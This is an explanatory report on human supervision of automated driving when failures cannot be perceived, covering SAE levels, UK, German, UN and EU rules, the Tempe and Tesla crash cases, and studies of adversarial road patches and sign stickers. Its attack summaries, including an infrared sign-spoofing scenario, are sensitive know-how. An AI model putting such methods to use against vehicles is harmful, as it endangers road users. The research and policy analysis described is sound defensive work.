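# Human oversight of automated systems whose failures the overseer cannot perceive

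## What is a failure that a supervisor cannot perceive?

In human oversight of an automated system, a machine does a job while a person, the supervisor, watches it, ready to correct it or take over when it goes wrong. Supervisors include pilots flying on autopilot, officers on a ship's bridge, operators in the control room of a chemical plant and drivers of cars that steer themselves. Much of the case for allowing an imperfect machine on a public road depends on the supervisor. For oversight to work, the supervisor must see, hear or feel some evidence of the failure in time to act. A car that has misread a sign, lost a lane line or miscalculated its own position may give the driver no such evidence.

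### What the supervisor has to do

A supervisor must notice that something is off, understand what it means, decide what to do, and do it. The first two steps correspond roughly to what psychologists call situation awareness. In their driving-simulator study *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) define it in the usual way, as perceiving what is present, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. They assume that drivers must do all of this before they can choose and carry out a suitable action. If so, quick reflexes don't help a driver who hasn't noticed the problem.

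How much a supervisor must watch depends on the level of automation. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the standard engineering vocabulary for automated driving, defines six levels, from 0 to 5, and the middle two matter most for supervision. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout and supervise the system, which means monitoring it and responding when it does something inappropriate. In one of the standard's examples, a driver notices that cruise control is not keeping its distance in a curve, and brakes.

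At Level 3, the system performs the whole driving task within set conditions. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, an industry association, says the driver has no obligation to monitor the road or the system, as long as they remain available to resume driving. When the system is about to reach its limits or detects a fault in itself, it issues a takeover request, a signal that the driver must resume control. The system should then keep driving for at least several seconds.

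SAE International distinguishes monitoring from receptivity. A person can hear a fire alarm without having monitored it. The Level 3 driver must be receptive in this way to takeover requests and to evident faults, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car to the left. In another of the standard's examples, the glass falls out of the left-hand mirror while the car is driving itself on a free-flowing highway. The driver is not expected to notice this failure, which is not apparent and does not affect the automated driving. The troublesome failures are just as hard to see but do affect the driving. The driver is responsible for finding them at Level 2, but at Level 3 the automated system monitors its own performance, so there may be nobody looking for a fault that the system misses and the driver cannot feel.

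Some faults trigger a warning, as in another of SAE International's examples, where a camera stops detecting lane markings reliably, a message appears on the console and the steering feature switches itself off. In a silent failure, the system keeps operating and gives no warning. Wang and colleagues describe the typical case, in which the system keeps controlling the car and issues no takeover request even though its internal picture of the scene no longer matches the road. They think such failures are likely to be more common at Level 2 than failures with a request. "Failure" also has a broader meaning here than in the SAE standard, where a "system failure" does not include a passing lapse by a Level 1 or 2 feature that stems from the limits of its design. A Level 2 car that misreads one sign and then carries on normally has not failed in the standard's sense, though the error may well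 cause a crash.

The remaining term is the time budget. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, defines it as the time from the takeover request until the system disengages. That suits Level 3, but a silent failure comes with no request. A broader definition starts at the first cue or warning of any kind available to the supervisor and ends when harm can no longer be avoided.

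### Why a machine misreads an ordinary picture

A camera passes an image to the car's computer as a grid of numbers. A neural network turns those numbers into a label, such as "stop sign", through many layers of weighted sums. During training, software adjusts the weights using a large set of labelled pictures until the network labels most of them correctly. Training does not require the network to rely on the octagon, the red paint or the four letters that a person would use.

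An attacker can exploit differences between human and machine perception by changing an image, object or signal so that a machine misreads it. Researchers call the change a perturbation and the altered input an adversarial example. *Can you hear me now?* (2020), a comparison of human and machine perception, describes a picture of an orange that a machine classifies as a missile and a piece of music that it interprets as the command "Call 911 now". People may not notice the change.

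An image of 200 by 200 pixels, with three colour values for each pixel, consists of 120,000 numbers. If an attacker shifts each number by one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255, nobody will see the change. But if the attacker chooses the direction of each shift so that they all move the network's score the same way, the 120,000 small effects add up. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels itself out. Its typical total effect grows only with the square root of the number of shifts, so it is about 350 times the effect of a single shift. How a network handles ordinary grain in a picture is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle a chosen pattern of the same strength.

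One early explanation of adversarial examples, among several listed in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), is that networks respond to their input too much like one long weighted sum. Real networks are more complicated, and researchers have not settled the question. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks pick up patterns that predict the right label in the training data but are brittle and mean nothing to people. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute much of the problem to superposition, in which a network's internal representation holds more features than it has room to keep apart. Their evidence comes from toy models and one image classifier. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*,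 tries to join the two accounts by arguing that networks trained to resist perturbations drop the brittle features, have fewer features left to store, and so pack them less tightly. He still calls the origin of adversarial examples an open question.

Under any of these theories, how a picture looks to a supervisor is weak evidence of how the machine will label it. Perturbations can also mislead people. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* mentions an experiment in which specially built perturbations cut human accuracy by about 10% within 60 to 70 milliseconds, although a driver normally has far longer than that to look at a sign.

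Invisible noise is also awkward to use on a road. Marchiori, Brighente and Conti (2024), in *Crash Course*, point out that an attacker would have to alter the camera's images before they reached the network or reprint the entire sign. Researchers have therefore turned to patches stuck onto real objects. Drivers can see these patches but not their effect on the machine.

### Cause, error and consequence

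When a machine goes wrong, a supervisor might perceive the cause (whatever misleads the system), the error (the system's wrong reading), or the consequence (the wrong movement or outcome that follows). Each can be visible or hidden independently of the others.

| Case | Cause | Error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd stickers on a stop sign | Visible, looks harmless | Hidden, unless a display shows the sign as the car read it | Visible late: the car does not slow |
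| Sign altered by light outside human vision | Hidden | Hidden, with the same exception | Visible late: the car does not slow |
| Falsified satellite position | Hidden | Hidden: a wrong map position looks like a right one | Visible once the vehicle drifts |
| Fog or glare | Visible | Hidden, unless the car warns that its view is poor | Visible late: the car does not react to something ahead |

The driver sees the stickers, perhaps puts them down to vandalism, and still reads the sign correctly. If the car misreads it, the driver's first evidence of this is that the car does not brake, and a missing action is hard to spot. At 50 km/h, gentle braking (2.5 metres per second squared) has to begin about 39 metres before the line. Until then, a car that is going to stop and a car that is not behave identically. Emergency braking on a dry road (about 7 metres per second squared) needs some 14 metres.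 The driver therefore has 25 metres, or a little under two seconds, to notice that the car is not braking and hit the pedal. Liang and colleagues cite average takeover times of between 0.69 and 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds, for drivers who had received an explicit request to take over. A driver who is already watching the road may well be faster, but has no request to respond to.

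An attacker could also replace the stickers with light that people can't see. Many camera chips respond to near-infrared light, which is just beyond the red end of human vision, unless a filter removes it. A pattern of this light on a sign would appear in the camera's image, but the driver would see a clean sign. Even a driver who knows about adversarial stickers and inspects every sign for them would find nothing, and would be left with the same two seconds or so.

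A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals, and a transmitter that imitates those signals can cause it to calculate a false position. The false position may be shown on a map, but its marker looks the same as a correct one. If the false position moves slowly away from the true one, a vehicle that steers by it also starts to drift slowly. A driver can check for this drift against the lane lines, but a navigator on open water has no similar markings to check against.

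Fog and glare are the most ordinary of the four cases and involve no attacker. The driver knows that visibility is poor but not whether the camera still delivers a usable picture, because a camera and an eye stop making out the scene at different points. Some cars have degradation detection, software that checks whether the car's own sensors can still detect the road. In October 2024 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which Tesla labels partial automation, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency's information request to Tesla describes these as relatively common driving conditions. CleanTechnica (2026), a trade news site, quoted the agency's findings in March 2026. By then NHTSA was concerned that the degradation detection itself "fails to detect and/or warn the driver appropriately"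 in such conditions, had counted nine crashes, and had moved the case up to an engineering analysis. The investigation is not finished, and the crash count does not show what each driver saw or did.

A hidden failure is different from a hidden hazard, though the two are easy to confuse. Wang and colleagues staged silent failures with both visible and hidden hazards in their simulator. In one, a pedestrian crossed in full view against a red light. In another, a pedestrian came out from behind a parked car, and the only early clue was the parked car itself, visible from about 70 metres. A driver can see the first pedestrian clearly and still wrongly assume that the car has detected them too.

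### Could not notice, or did not notice

People also miss things that are visible. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021) present considerable evidence of this in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, a review of a decade of research. Sharp vision covers only about two degrees, roughly a thumb's width at arm's length, and looking straight at an object does not guarantee awareness of it. Drivers who are talking to a passenger overlook hazards. Others look towards a motorcycle at a junction and still pull out in front of it, a common error known as "looked but failed to see". In some experiments, drivers missed changes to traffic signs even when told to watch for changes, although the motion and lighting cues that normally reveal a change were weak or absent.

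These are failures of attention, and a more attentive driver might have avoided them. Drivers can also miss a problem because they misunderstand the machine. A driver who assumes that the car reads signs the way people do will see the stickers or the fog without suspecting a problem. Better instruction could help with the fog, but it could do less for the stickers, since an attacker generally needs a computer to find a pattern that works, and a driver cannot tell by looking which graffiti is harmless.

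A fair test is whether an alert person in the same seat, watching the road and with a sound general knowledge of the system, would get a usable cue before harm became unavoidable. If not, nobody could have perceived the failure in time, and neither a camera that checks the driver's gaze nor a stricter instruction to pay attention would have changed the outcome. By this test, the infrared sign is imperceptible until the moment when the car should have begun to brake, and barely perceptible after that. Many cases fall in between like this, so the time available to react matters as much as visibility.

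### Accidents and attacks

The supervisor has to complete the same four steps in the time left whether a failure comes from low sun or an attacker's printed stickers. Security researchers sometimes rely on those steps too. Marchiori and colleagues reason that attackers without access to a car's model will make attempts that are easier to detect, so at Level 3 the human driver can take over. Their work-in-progress paper does not test this argument on drivers, and the argument assumes that somebody or something detects the attempt.

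They are more convincing about the practical obstacles. An attacker has to know which road the target will take and apply the patch carefully, and weather or changing light can still spoil the effect. But an attacker who manages this can choose the moment, such as just after a blind bend, or on a wet night when the driver is tired and the two seconds have shrunk to one. Ordinary test driving can give some idea of how often glare or a worn lane line causes trouble, but it reveals very little about the risk from someone who waits for the worst place to cause it.

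## How far do the rules rely on people noticing?

Laws and technical standards divide responsibility for noticing failures among the driver, the vehicle and the manufacturer. At Level 2, the driver has to notice every failure. At Level 3, the driver has to respond to takeover requests and obvious problems, and the vehicle has to detect the rest. When the vehicle misses a failure that the driver can't see either, the rules mostly determine who is held responsible afterwards.

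One example makes the rules easier to compare. A motorway sign sets a limit of 60 km/h before some roadworks. Someone projects a pattern of infrared light onto the sign, so that the driver sees an ordinary 60 sign while the car reads 100. The car is doing 100 km/h and would have to start braking gently about 100 metres before the sign to slow to 60 by the time it reached it. It stays at 100 and hits a worker.

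### Level 2: the driver watches for everything

SAE International's *J3016* is a voluntary vocabulary with no legal force of its own. It defines each level of driving automation by the roles of the user, the driving automation system and the rest of the vehicle. At Level 2, the user keeps watch. The car has no matching duty to alert the user, since the standard excludes systems that only inform or warn the driver because they neither automate driving nor change the driver's role.

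UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since 22 September 2024, sets binding requirements for Level 2 cars. UNECE is the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, but many countries outside Europe also apply its vehicle regulations. The driver remains responsible throughout. The car must check that the driver is still engaged, for instance by monitoring their hands and gaze, and escalate its warnings if the driver does not respond. The Council of the EU listed changes to this regulation among those due for a vote in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the roughly 90 amendments adopted that month as clarifications that keep the existing rules applicable to vehicles with automated driving systems.

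In the example, the Level 2 driver had to act, and could see a sign showing 60 and a speedometer showing 100. An attentive person would probably spot the mismatch within a second or two of passing the sign, which may be too late for the worker. In Britain, speeding is an offence whatever the driver knew or intended, so this driver could also expect a speeding charge.

The driver's duty to catch errors stays the same when there is less to see. If the light makes the car read a genuine 100 sign as 30, the first cue is the car braking hard in fast traffic, with a lorry behind. The driver may have been looking straight at the sign, in which case the gaze camera would not have given a warning, but catching the error was still the driver's job.

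### Level 3: the driver watches for what is obvious

The person in the driver's seat has several names at Level 3. *J3016* uses "fallback-ready user", the newest UN rules use "fallback user", and British law uses "user-in-charge". Newly Possible's *Automated Driving Roles* compares these terms but avoids a single definition because the roles do not match exactly.

Besides takeover requests, this user must respond under *J3016* only to "evident" failures. Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, a law firm's reproduction of the standard's role table, gives the automated system the job of finding its own failures. Standardland's *DDT performance-relevant system failure*, an entry in a Czech database of transport standards, defines such a failure as a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving on a sustained basis. (DDT is the "dynamic driving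 task", the moment-to-moment work of driving.)

The infrared sign fails to meet this test in two ways. Nothing about it is evident from the driver's seat, and, as at Level 2, one misread sign arguably does not count as a failure. The user may still intervene, since Standardland's *Level 3 ADS* lists "other reasons" for doing so besides requests and failures, but a freedom to intervene is much weaker than a duty to look for problems.

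The people who developed the standard did not want the user to have to rescue the car at the last moment. One of them told SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering, in 2021 that it makes no sense to hand over control in a situation that is both safety-critical and time-critical. The vehicle has to deal with the emergency first and hand over afterwards. That is sensible, but it depends on the vehicle detecting the emergency.

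Germany wrote a similar division into its Road Traffic Act. Under section 1b, a driver using a highly or fully automated function may turn away from the traffic and the controls but must stay ready to perceive a need to take over. The driver must take over without delay if the system requests it, or if the driver recognises, or must recognise because of obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the function as intended no longer exist. According to a paper published by the Bundestag, the German parliament, "without delay" means without culpable hesitation, and compliance is assessed case by case. Under section 1a, as published by the legal publisher Haufe, whoever activates the function is still legally the driver while the car steers itself.

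Our driver was reading emails, as German law allows. The car issued no takeover request, and a clean sign is hardly an obvious circumstance, so the driver seems to have breached no duty. The answer might change if the driver had glanced up and noticed the car doing 100 past a 60 sign, because actual recognition can also trigger the duty. A court would have to decide whether one missed speed limit means that the conditions for intended use have ended. A driver who looks up therefore runs more legal risk than one who keeps reading, which is a slightly awkward result.

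The injured worker could still claim compensation from the vehicle's keeper. The Bundestag's research service explains in its 2026 overview of the law that the keeper is liable regardless of fault, while the driver's liability depends on fault. The keeper's insurer would normally pay, but it might try to argue that a sabotaged sign counts as force majeure, for which German law makes an exception.

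UN Regulation 157 sets technical requirements for one kind of Level 3 system, automated lane keeping on motorways. According to the introduction reproduced by Lexploria, a legal database, the car must hand over safely and be able to stop if the driver does not respond properly. On-board screens that the driver was using for something else must switch off as soon as the takeover request begins. Ordinarily, the driver has at least ten seconds before the car may start to stop by itself, during which it travels about 280 metres at 100 km/h. In the example, the car issues no takeover request because it has registered the limit as 100 and detects no problem.

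The UK has moved furthest from relying on a watching driver. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets a minister authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally while nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. A car that is safe only while someone watches it does not qualify, and its driver keeps all the responsibilities of an ordinary driver.

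The Act closely regulates the takeover request, which it calls a transition demand. Ministers must set requirements to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that anyone who might legally be in charge, including people with disabilities, can perceive the demand. The user must have enough time to prepare and take control, and the car must keep driving safely and legally during that time. When the time runs out, the car must give another signal and deal safely with a user who has not responded.

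Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use*, gives the user-in-charge immunity from offences that arise from the way the vehicle drives. The immunity generally ends when the transition period does, but it can continue if the vehicle breaches the requirement to deal safely with a user who fails to take over. In court, the user has to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and, in the ordinary case, that no transition period had already ended.

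British law has its own, narrow version of the evident-failure test. A user-in-charge commits an offence if, when the feature was switched on, it would have been obvious to a competent and careful user that the vehicle's state made it dangerous to use in that way. A camera hanging off its bracket might meet that test, but a problem that first appears when the car reaches a sign twenty minutes later could not, however strangely the car then behaves.

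The user-in-charge in our example would therefore have a good defence, but others could face consequences under the Act. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually a company, with general responsibility for keeping it up to the self-driving standard. If the car commits a traffic infraction, the minister may vary, suspend or withdraw its authorisation. In England and Wales, the person who projected the light could face up to 14 years in prison under a new offence of causing danger that leads an automated vehicle to kill or seriously injure someone. That offence builds on an older one, which covers interference with traffic signs where the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. The sign would look harmless to passers-by, but the court may also consider what the accused knew.

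Not all of these protections are available yet. Some provisions of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* have not come into force, and the August 2024 version of its official text shows that section 46, which defines the user-in-charge, did not take effect when the Act became law. Ministers also cannot authorise any vehicle until a statement of safety principles is in effect.

### Rules that look to the manufacturer

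When a British vehicle travels with no user-in-charge, nobody inside has to watch for failures. Instead, a licensed operator must have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. An operator in a distant control room is even less likely than a passenger to notice that the car has misread a sign, unless the car's data show it.

The first global regulation on automated driving systems also puts most of the burden on the manufacturer. The UN's vehicle forum voted for it on 24 June 2026. UN News reported that the system must match or exceed a competent human driver, and that the manufacturer must show that it poses no unreasonable risk and keep monitoring it after sale. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified countries of draft Regulation 185 and gave them six months to object. It will fail if more than a fifth of them do. That timetable is longer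 than the roughly one month UN News expected, but it fits the January 2027 start that a UN official predicted in an AFP report carried in The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

The regulation does not cover assisted driving, so it changes nothing for the Level 2 driver. Its drafters chose to rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and reports from vehicles in use than on pass-or-fail tests, according to session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Whether anyone considers infrared light on signs therefore depends a good deal on how widely the manufacturer looks for hazards and how hard the approval authority questions the manufacturer. Any competent driver would have read the sign as 60, so the car in the example falls short of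 the human standard. The manufacturer could reply that a rare, deliberate attack does not amount to an unreasonable risk.

Some features under the UN rules still depend on a person. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) contains an SAE proposal that distinguishes features that rely on a fallback user from those that can perform the fallback response themselves. In October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, proposed changes to the rules for fallback users (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Before the car gave up control, the person would have to be physically positioned to operate the controls and have responded appropriately to the handover, though their gaze could move between several relevant areas. Warnings would have to reach more than one sense and escalate. If time ran out, the car would cancel the handover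 and bring itself to a safer state, and it would do so immediately if there had never been enough time.

These improvements to the handover are useful, but they apply only after the car or the user has decided that a handover should happen, so they would not help with our sign.

UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cyber security, requires manufacturers to assess the risks to each vehicle type, take measures to detect and prevent cyberattacks, and monitor for new ones, and it gives drivers no role in this. Its annex lists spoofed satellite-navigation messages among the threats but does not specifically list altered road signs, which can be used to attack a car without breaking into its electronics. Manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk, and they would have difficulty arguing that this one was unforeseeable, because attacks on sign-reading software have been published for about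 a decade.

The EU's AI Act covers both human oversight and deceptive inputs, but it barely applies to cars. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes detecting anomalies and unexpected performance, and overriding or stopping the system. Overseers should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Article 15 requires resilience against attack and lists adversarial examples among the things providers should guard against where appropriate. Article 15 is the relevant article for the infrared sign, because an overseer cannot detect an anomaly when nothing visible reveals it.

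Motor vehicles have their own approval laws, so Article 2 exempts them from most of the Act, including the direct effect of Articles 14 and 15. The European Commission must instead take those requirements into account when it writes certain new vehicle rules. The Act's listed high-risk uses include safety components in the management of road traffic, so software that controls a motorway's variable speed signs could come under Article 14 even though a car that reads the signs does not. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

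The United States has no binding federal equivalent. It backed a parallel UN text under a separate agreement, and in January 2026 NHTSA asked the public how the US position on the draft could relate to future domestic rules. In July the agency began collecting comments on new voluntary guidance. Without a binding rule, courts and prosecutors often decide after a crash what a supervisor should have noticed.

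### How courts and investigators divided the fault

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had been streaming a television programme on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. Once it recognised the danger, a built-in delay held back its response for one second, and an alert sounded only about 0.2 seconds before the collision.

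Vasquez could have seen the pedestrian, though not the software's changes in classification. The Board concluded in its 2019 report that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against complacency. Uber had moved from two people in each test car to one and had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

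*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a privately owned Level 2 car. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026), citing Electrek, the car ran through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The collision killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against the company.

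Tesla appealed, and in July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce them from $200 million to about $129 million. The plaintiffs answered that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that the driver was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In a further filing in November, Tesla blamed the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The verdict could still change, so it is an unreliable guide to what manufacturers will owe in future.

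In both crashes, the driver had some chance of perceiving the failure. The red light and the parked car in Florida were visible, and so was Herzberg, though only for a few seconds in the dark. But the cases do show that an inquiry can look beyond the driver's inattention. The Miami jury held both sides responsible, and the investigators in Tempe examined decisions Uber had made months before the crash.

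### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish gave the best-known account of how such inquiries can go wrong. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that people may assign responsibility for an automated system's behaviour to a human who had little control over it. She compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, she argues, and so protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

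The argument is that automation takes over most of the control, leaving the person only to watch and step in. When something goes wrong, the public, investigators and courts look for the last person who could have stopped it, and judge that person as though they had been in full control. Decisions by engineers and managers attract less attention because they are harder to see and are spread across many people.

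Tempe fits this account only partly. Vasquez had no say over the disabled braking, the one-second delay or the missing second operator, and she was the only person convicted, but she did control where she looked. The Level 2 driver in the phantom-30 example fits it much better, because that driver can do everything the law requires and still have no usable cue before the car brakes.

Defenders of the driver's duty can point out that it prevents crashes. Most failures on the road are visible, and drivers who expect to be held responsible for missing them have a reason to watch. A rule that excused supervisors whenever the machine made the first mistake would remove that reason. *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (Kang, 2026) reports that a manufacturers' association made a related argument in the Tesla appeal, saying the verdict would punish carmakers for failing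 to prevent reckless driving. The duty's benefit is hard to measure because the crashes that attentive drivers avert are rarely recorded, but the Tempe findings suggest that it is real.

This is a good reply for visible hazards, but it does not justify blaming someone for missing an infrared pattern, because no penalty can make a person see it. A duty on the driver also does not require a lighter one on the manufacturer. *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation* (Curley, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' lawyers' association's argument that product liability encourages companies to build safer products. Apart from the attacker, only the manufacturer in the example could have done something about the sign in advance, for instance by filtering out infrared light.

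The German and British rules for Level 3 limit the user's liability in nearly the right way, because they tie it largely to requests to take over and to obvious circumstances. The Level 2 rules contain no such limit. A court could add one by asking what a careful driver in that seat would have noticed before the outcome was known, but that question has little bearing on a strict offence such as speeding.

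Even a sympathetic court needs evidence, and the infrared light may be gone before the police arrive, leaving a normal sign and a driver who insists it always looked normal. The new UN regulation will require vehicles to store safety-relevant data, which might show what speed limit the car detected. That could become harder with end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from the camera image to the steering and may never produce a separate reading of the sign to check. In a paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan warned regulators in October 2026 that such systems give limited insight into their decisions and make it difficult to find the root cause of an accident.

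## How are attacks on signs and sensors hidden from people?

Infrared light on a speed sign can mislead a car without alerting its driver. Researchers have also tried marks that pass for dirt or graffiti, changes too small to see, flashes too brief to notice, other signals that humans can't sense, and false position data, which never appear in the scene. What would help, if anything, depends on why a person misses the attack. Training could in principle teach drivers to distrust certain marks on the road, but it can't enable them to see radio waves.

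Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, ground robots and drones, and traced how each kind of error would travel through the vehicle's systems. ("SoK" stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of review common in computer security.) They assume a conventional design in which perception software finds objects and lane lines, localisation software works out where the vehicle is, and tracking and prediction software estimates where everything else is going. Planning software then chooses a path, which the steering and brakes follow, so a false reading causes harm only if its effects persist through all these stages.

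### Marks that look like dirt or graffiti

Drivers can see marks of this kind but take them for something harmless. The network receives the same marks through the camera but treats them as evidence of something else, such as a bend in the lane.

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) traces most of the sequence from one such attack to a crash. The attack targets lane centring, the Level 2 feature that steers a car along the middle of its lane. The study used a late-2019 version of OpenPilot, an open-source system that owners can add to many ordinary cars. The attack consists of a patch of road surface with grey-white marks that resemble dirt, and it leaves the painted lane lines unchanged.

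Lane centring is a loop in which the camera photographs the road, a network draws the left and right lane lines, software plots a path midway between them, and the steering follows that path. One misread picture does almost nothing, because the system limits how fast the wheels can turn. Sato and colleagues calculate that at 45 mph (72 km/h), a single bad frame moves the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres before the next frame arrives. The patch therefore has to keep causing errors from frame to frame, while the car's movement changes the camera's view. If the network draws the lane bending left, the car steers left, and the next picture shows the patch from a new position. The researchers had to predict and allow for this drift.

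The attack counted as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, a limit chosen because it is often used as the average driver's reaction time to a road hazard. Leaving the lane meant moving 0.735 metres sideways on a highway and 0.285 metres on a local road. The main test used 80 scenarios from recordings of real drives in California. The attack succeeded in 97.5% of them with the faintest marks and in all of them with two bolder versions. In the successful cases, the car left its lane after about 0.9 seconds on average.

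Each of the study's four main tests left out some part of a real attack.

| Test | What was real | What was missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | The footage and the lane-centring software | A physical patch and a moving car | Out of the lane in at least 97.5% of 80 scenarios |
| Printed model at 1:12 scale | A printed patch and the system's own camera | A moving car | Software chose to steer 24.5° left; without the patch, 0.9° right |
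| Driving simulator | The lane-centring software | The road, the car and the patch | Hit a barrier or an oncoming truck from all 18 starting positions |
| Toyota Camry at about 45 km/h | The car, the road and cardboard obstacles | The patch: researchers fed false lane data into the software | Hit the boxes in 10 runs out of 10; without the false data, in none |

The Camry runs are the most worrying for a supervisor because the car had other safety features that might have helped. Lane departure warning did not go off because it relied on the same lane detection as the steering. Forward collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. Automatic emergency braking never activated.

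Still, nobody drove a full-size car over a printed patch, so the study does not demonstrate the attack from start to finish. The researchers had full knowledge of the one system they attacked, and patches made for one version of its lane detector worked on other versions 63% of the time on average. The patches in the main test were wider than a traffic lane and at least 24 metres long, and the success rate dropped to 66% at 12 metres. The printed model worked in light ranging from sunset to an overcast midday, but the study did not cover full sun, which is many times brighter.

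The comparison between 0.9 and 2.5 seconds also needs care. The researchers took the 2.5 seconds from general practice and did not measure it. A driver with both hands on the wheel would feel it turn, and the shortest average takeover time in the review by Liang and colleagues was 0.69 seconds. A car that leaves its lane has also not yet crashed. The driver has longer to recover if there is an empty hard shoulder alongside, but may have no extra time if a lorry is oncoming.

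Before the car swerves, the driver can notice only the patch. The researchers asked 100 people with driving experience to imagine that lane centring was on, and showed them still pictures of a local road at five moments, from 3 seconds to 1 second before the car would leave its lane. For each picture, they asked whether the person would take over, without mentioning security. At 2.5 seconds, fewer than 15% said they would take over for the two fainter versions of the patch, about as many as for a repair patch with no dirt on it. Even with the boldest marks, fewer than 25% said they would take over just before the attack began to work.

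These people could see the marks and did not think them dangerous, so the survey measured suspicion rather than visibility. Looking at a picture in an online survey is very different from looking through the windscreen of a moving car, and asking the question may have prompted some people to say yes. On the other hand, the researchers excluded anyone who would have taken over on the same road without a patch, which removed the most cautious drivers.

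Sato and colleagues also tried a more obvious forgery, drawing a false white lane line among the real ones over the same 12-metre stretch. It succeeded in only 2.5% of scenarios. (Researchers at Tencent had earlier used stickers to make Tesla's Autopilot follow false lines, but on a road surface with no real ones.) A driver who looks out for things that would confuse a person is therefore watching for the much less effective attack.

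### Stickers on signs, tried on production cars

Adversarial stickers on signs are hidden in much the same way, although they are easier to notice than dirt. UC Irvine (2025) describes its researchers' stickers as swirling, multicoloured designs. If a sticker works, the car's network does not detect the sign, so the planning software does not brake for it.

Most tests of such stickers have used networks in a laboratory. An exception, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), claimed consistent success against a commercial car's sign reader in real driving. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) checked how general such results are. They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph limit signs from four 2023 and 2024 car models, all from popular US brands.

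The manufacturers keep their software secret, so the researchers designed the stickers against publicly available networks and hoped they would also work on the cars. This is called a transfer attack. The researchers used three published methods, each with two different networks. Not every car reads both kinds of sign, which left 30 combinations of method, network, car and sign, and the researchers tested each one three times.

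The stickers failed completely in 28 of the 30 combinations. The other two worked in all three runs, and both hid a stop sign from the same car, which still read the speed limit signs correctly. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfers. The published figures also did not predict which attack would work. The method with the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, had previously fooled an unnamed commercial car but failed on all four of these. One of the two that worked had a reported rate of only 18.9%.

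Three runs is a small sample. A sticker that worked half the time would still fail all three runs in one case out of eight, so a single zero is weak evidence, though bad luck does not explain 28 of them. The low test speed is a more serious limit. For safety, Wang, Xie and colleagues drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. At that speed, the car took about 22 seconds to reach the sign from 50 metres away, compared with under four at 30 mph. This gave it far more time to recognise the sign at least once, which is enough to defeat the attack.

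The researchers showed each of the four stationary cars a sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove the car past the empty spot. Three of the cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking software discards an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed the place where they had detected it.

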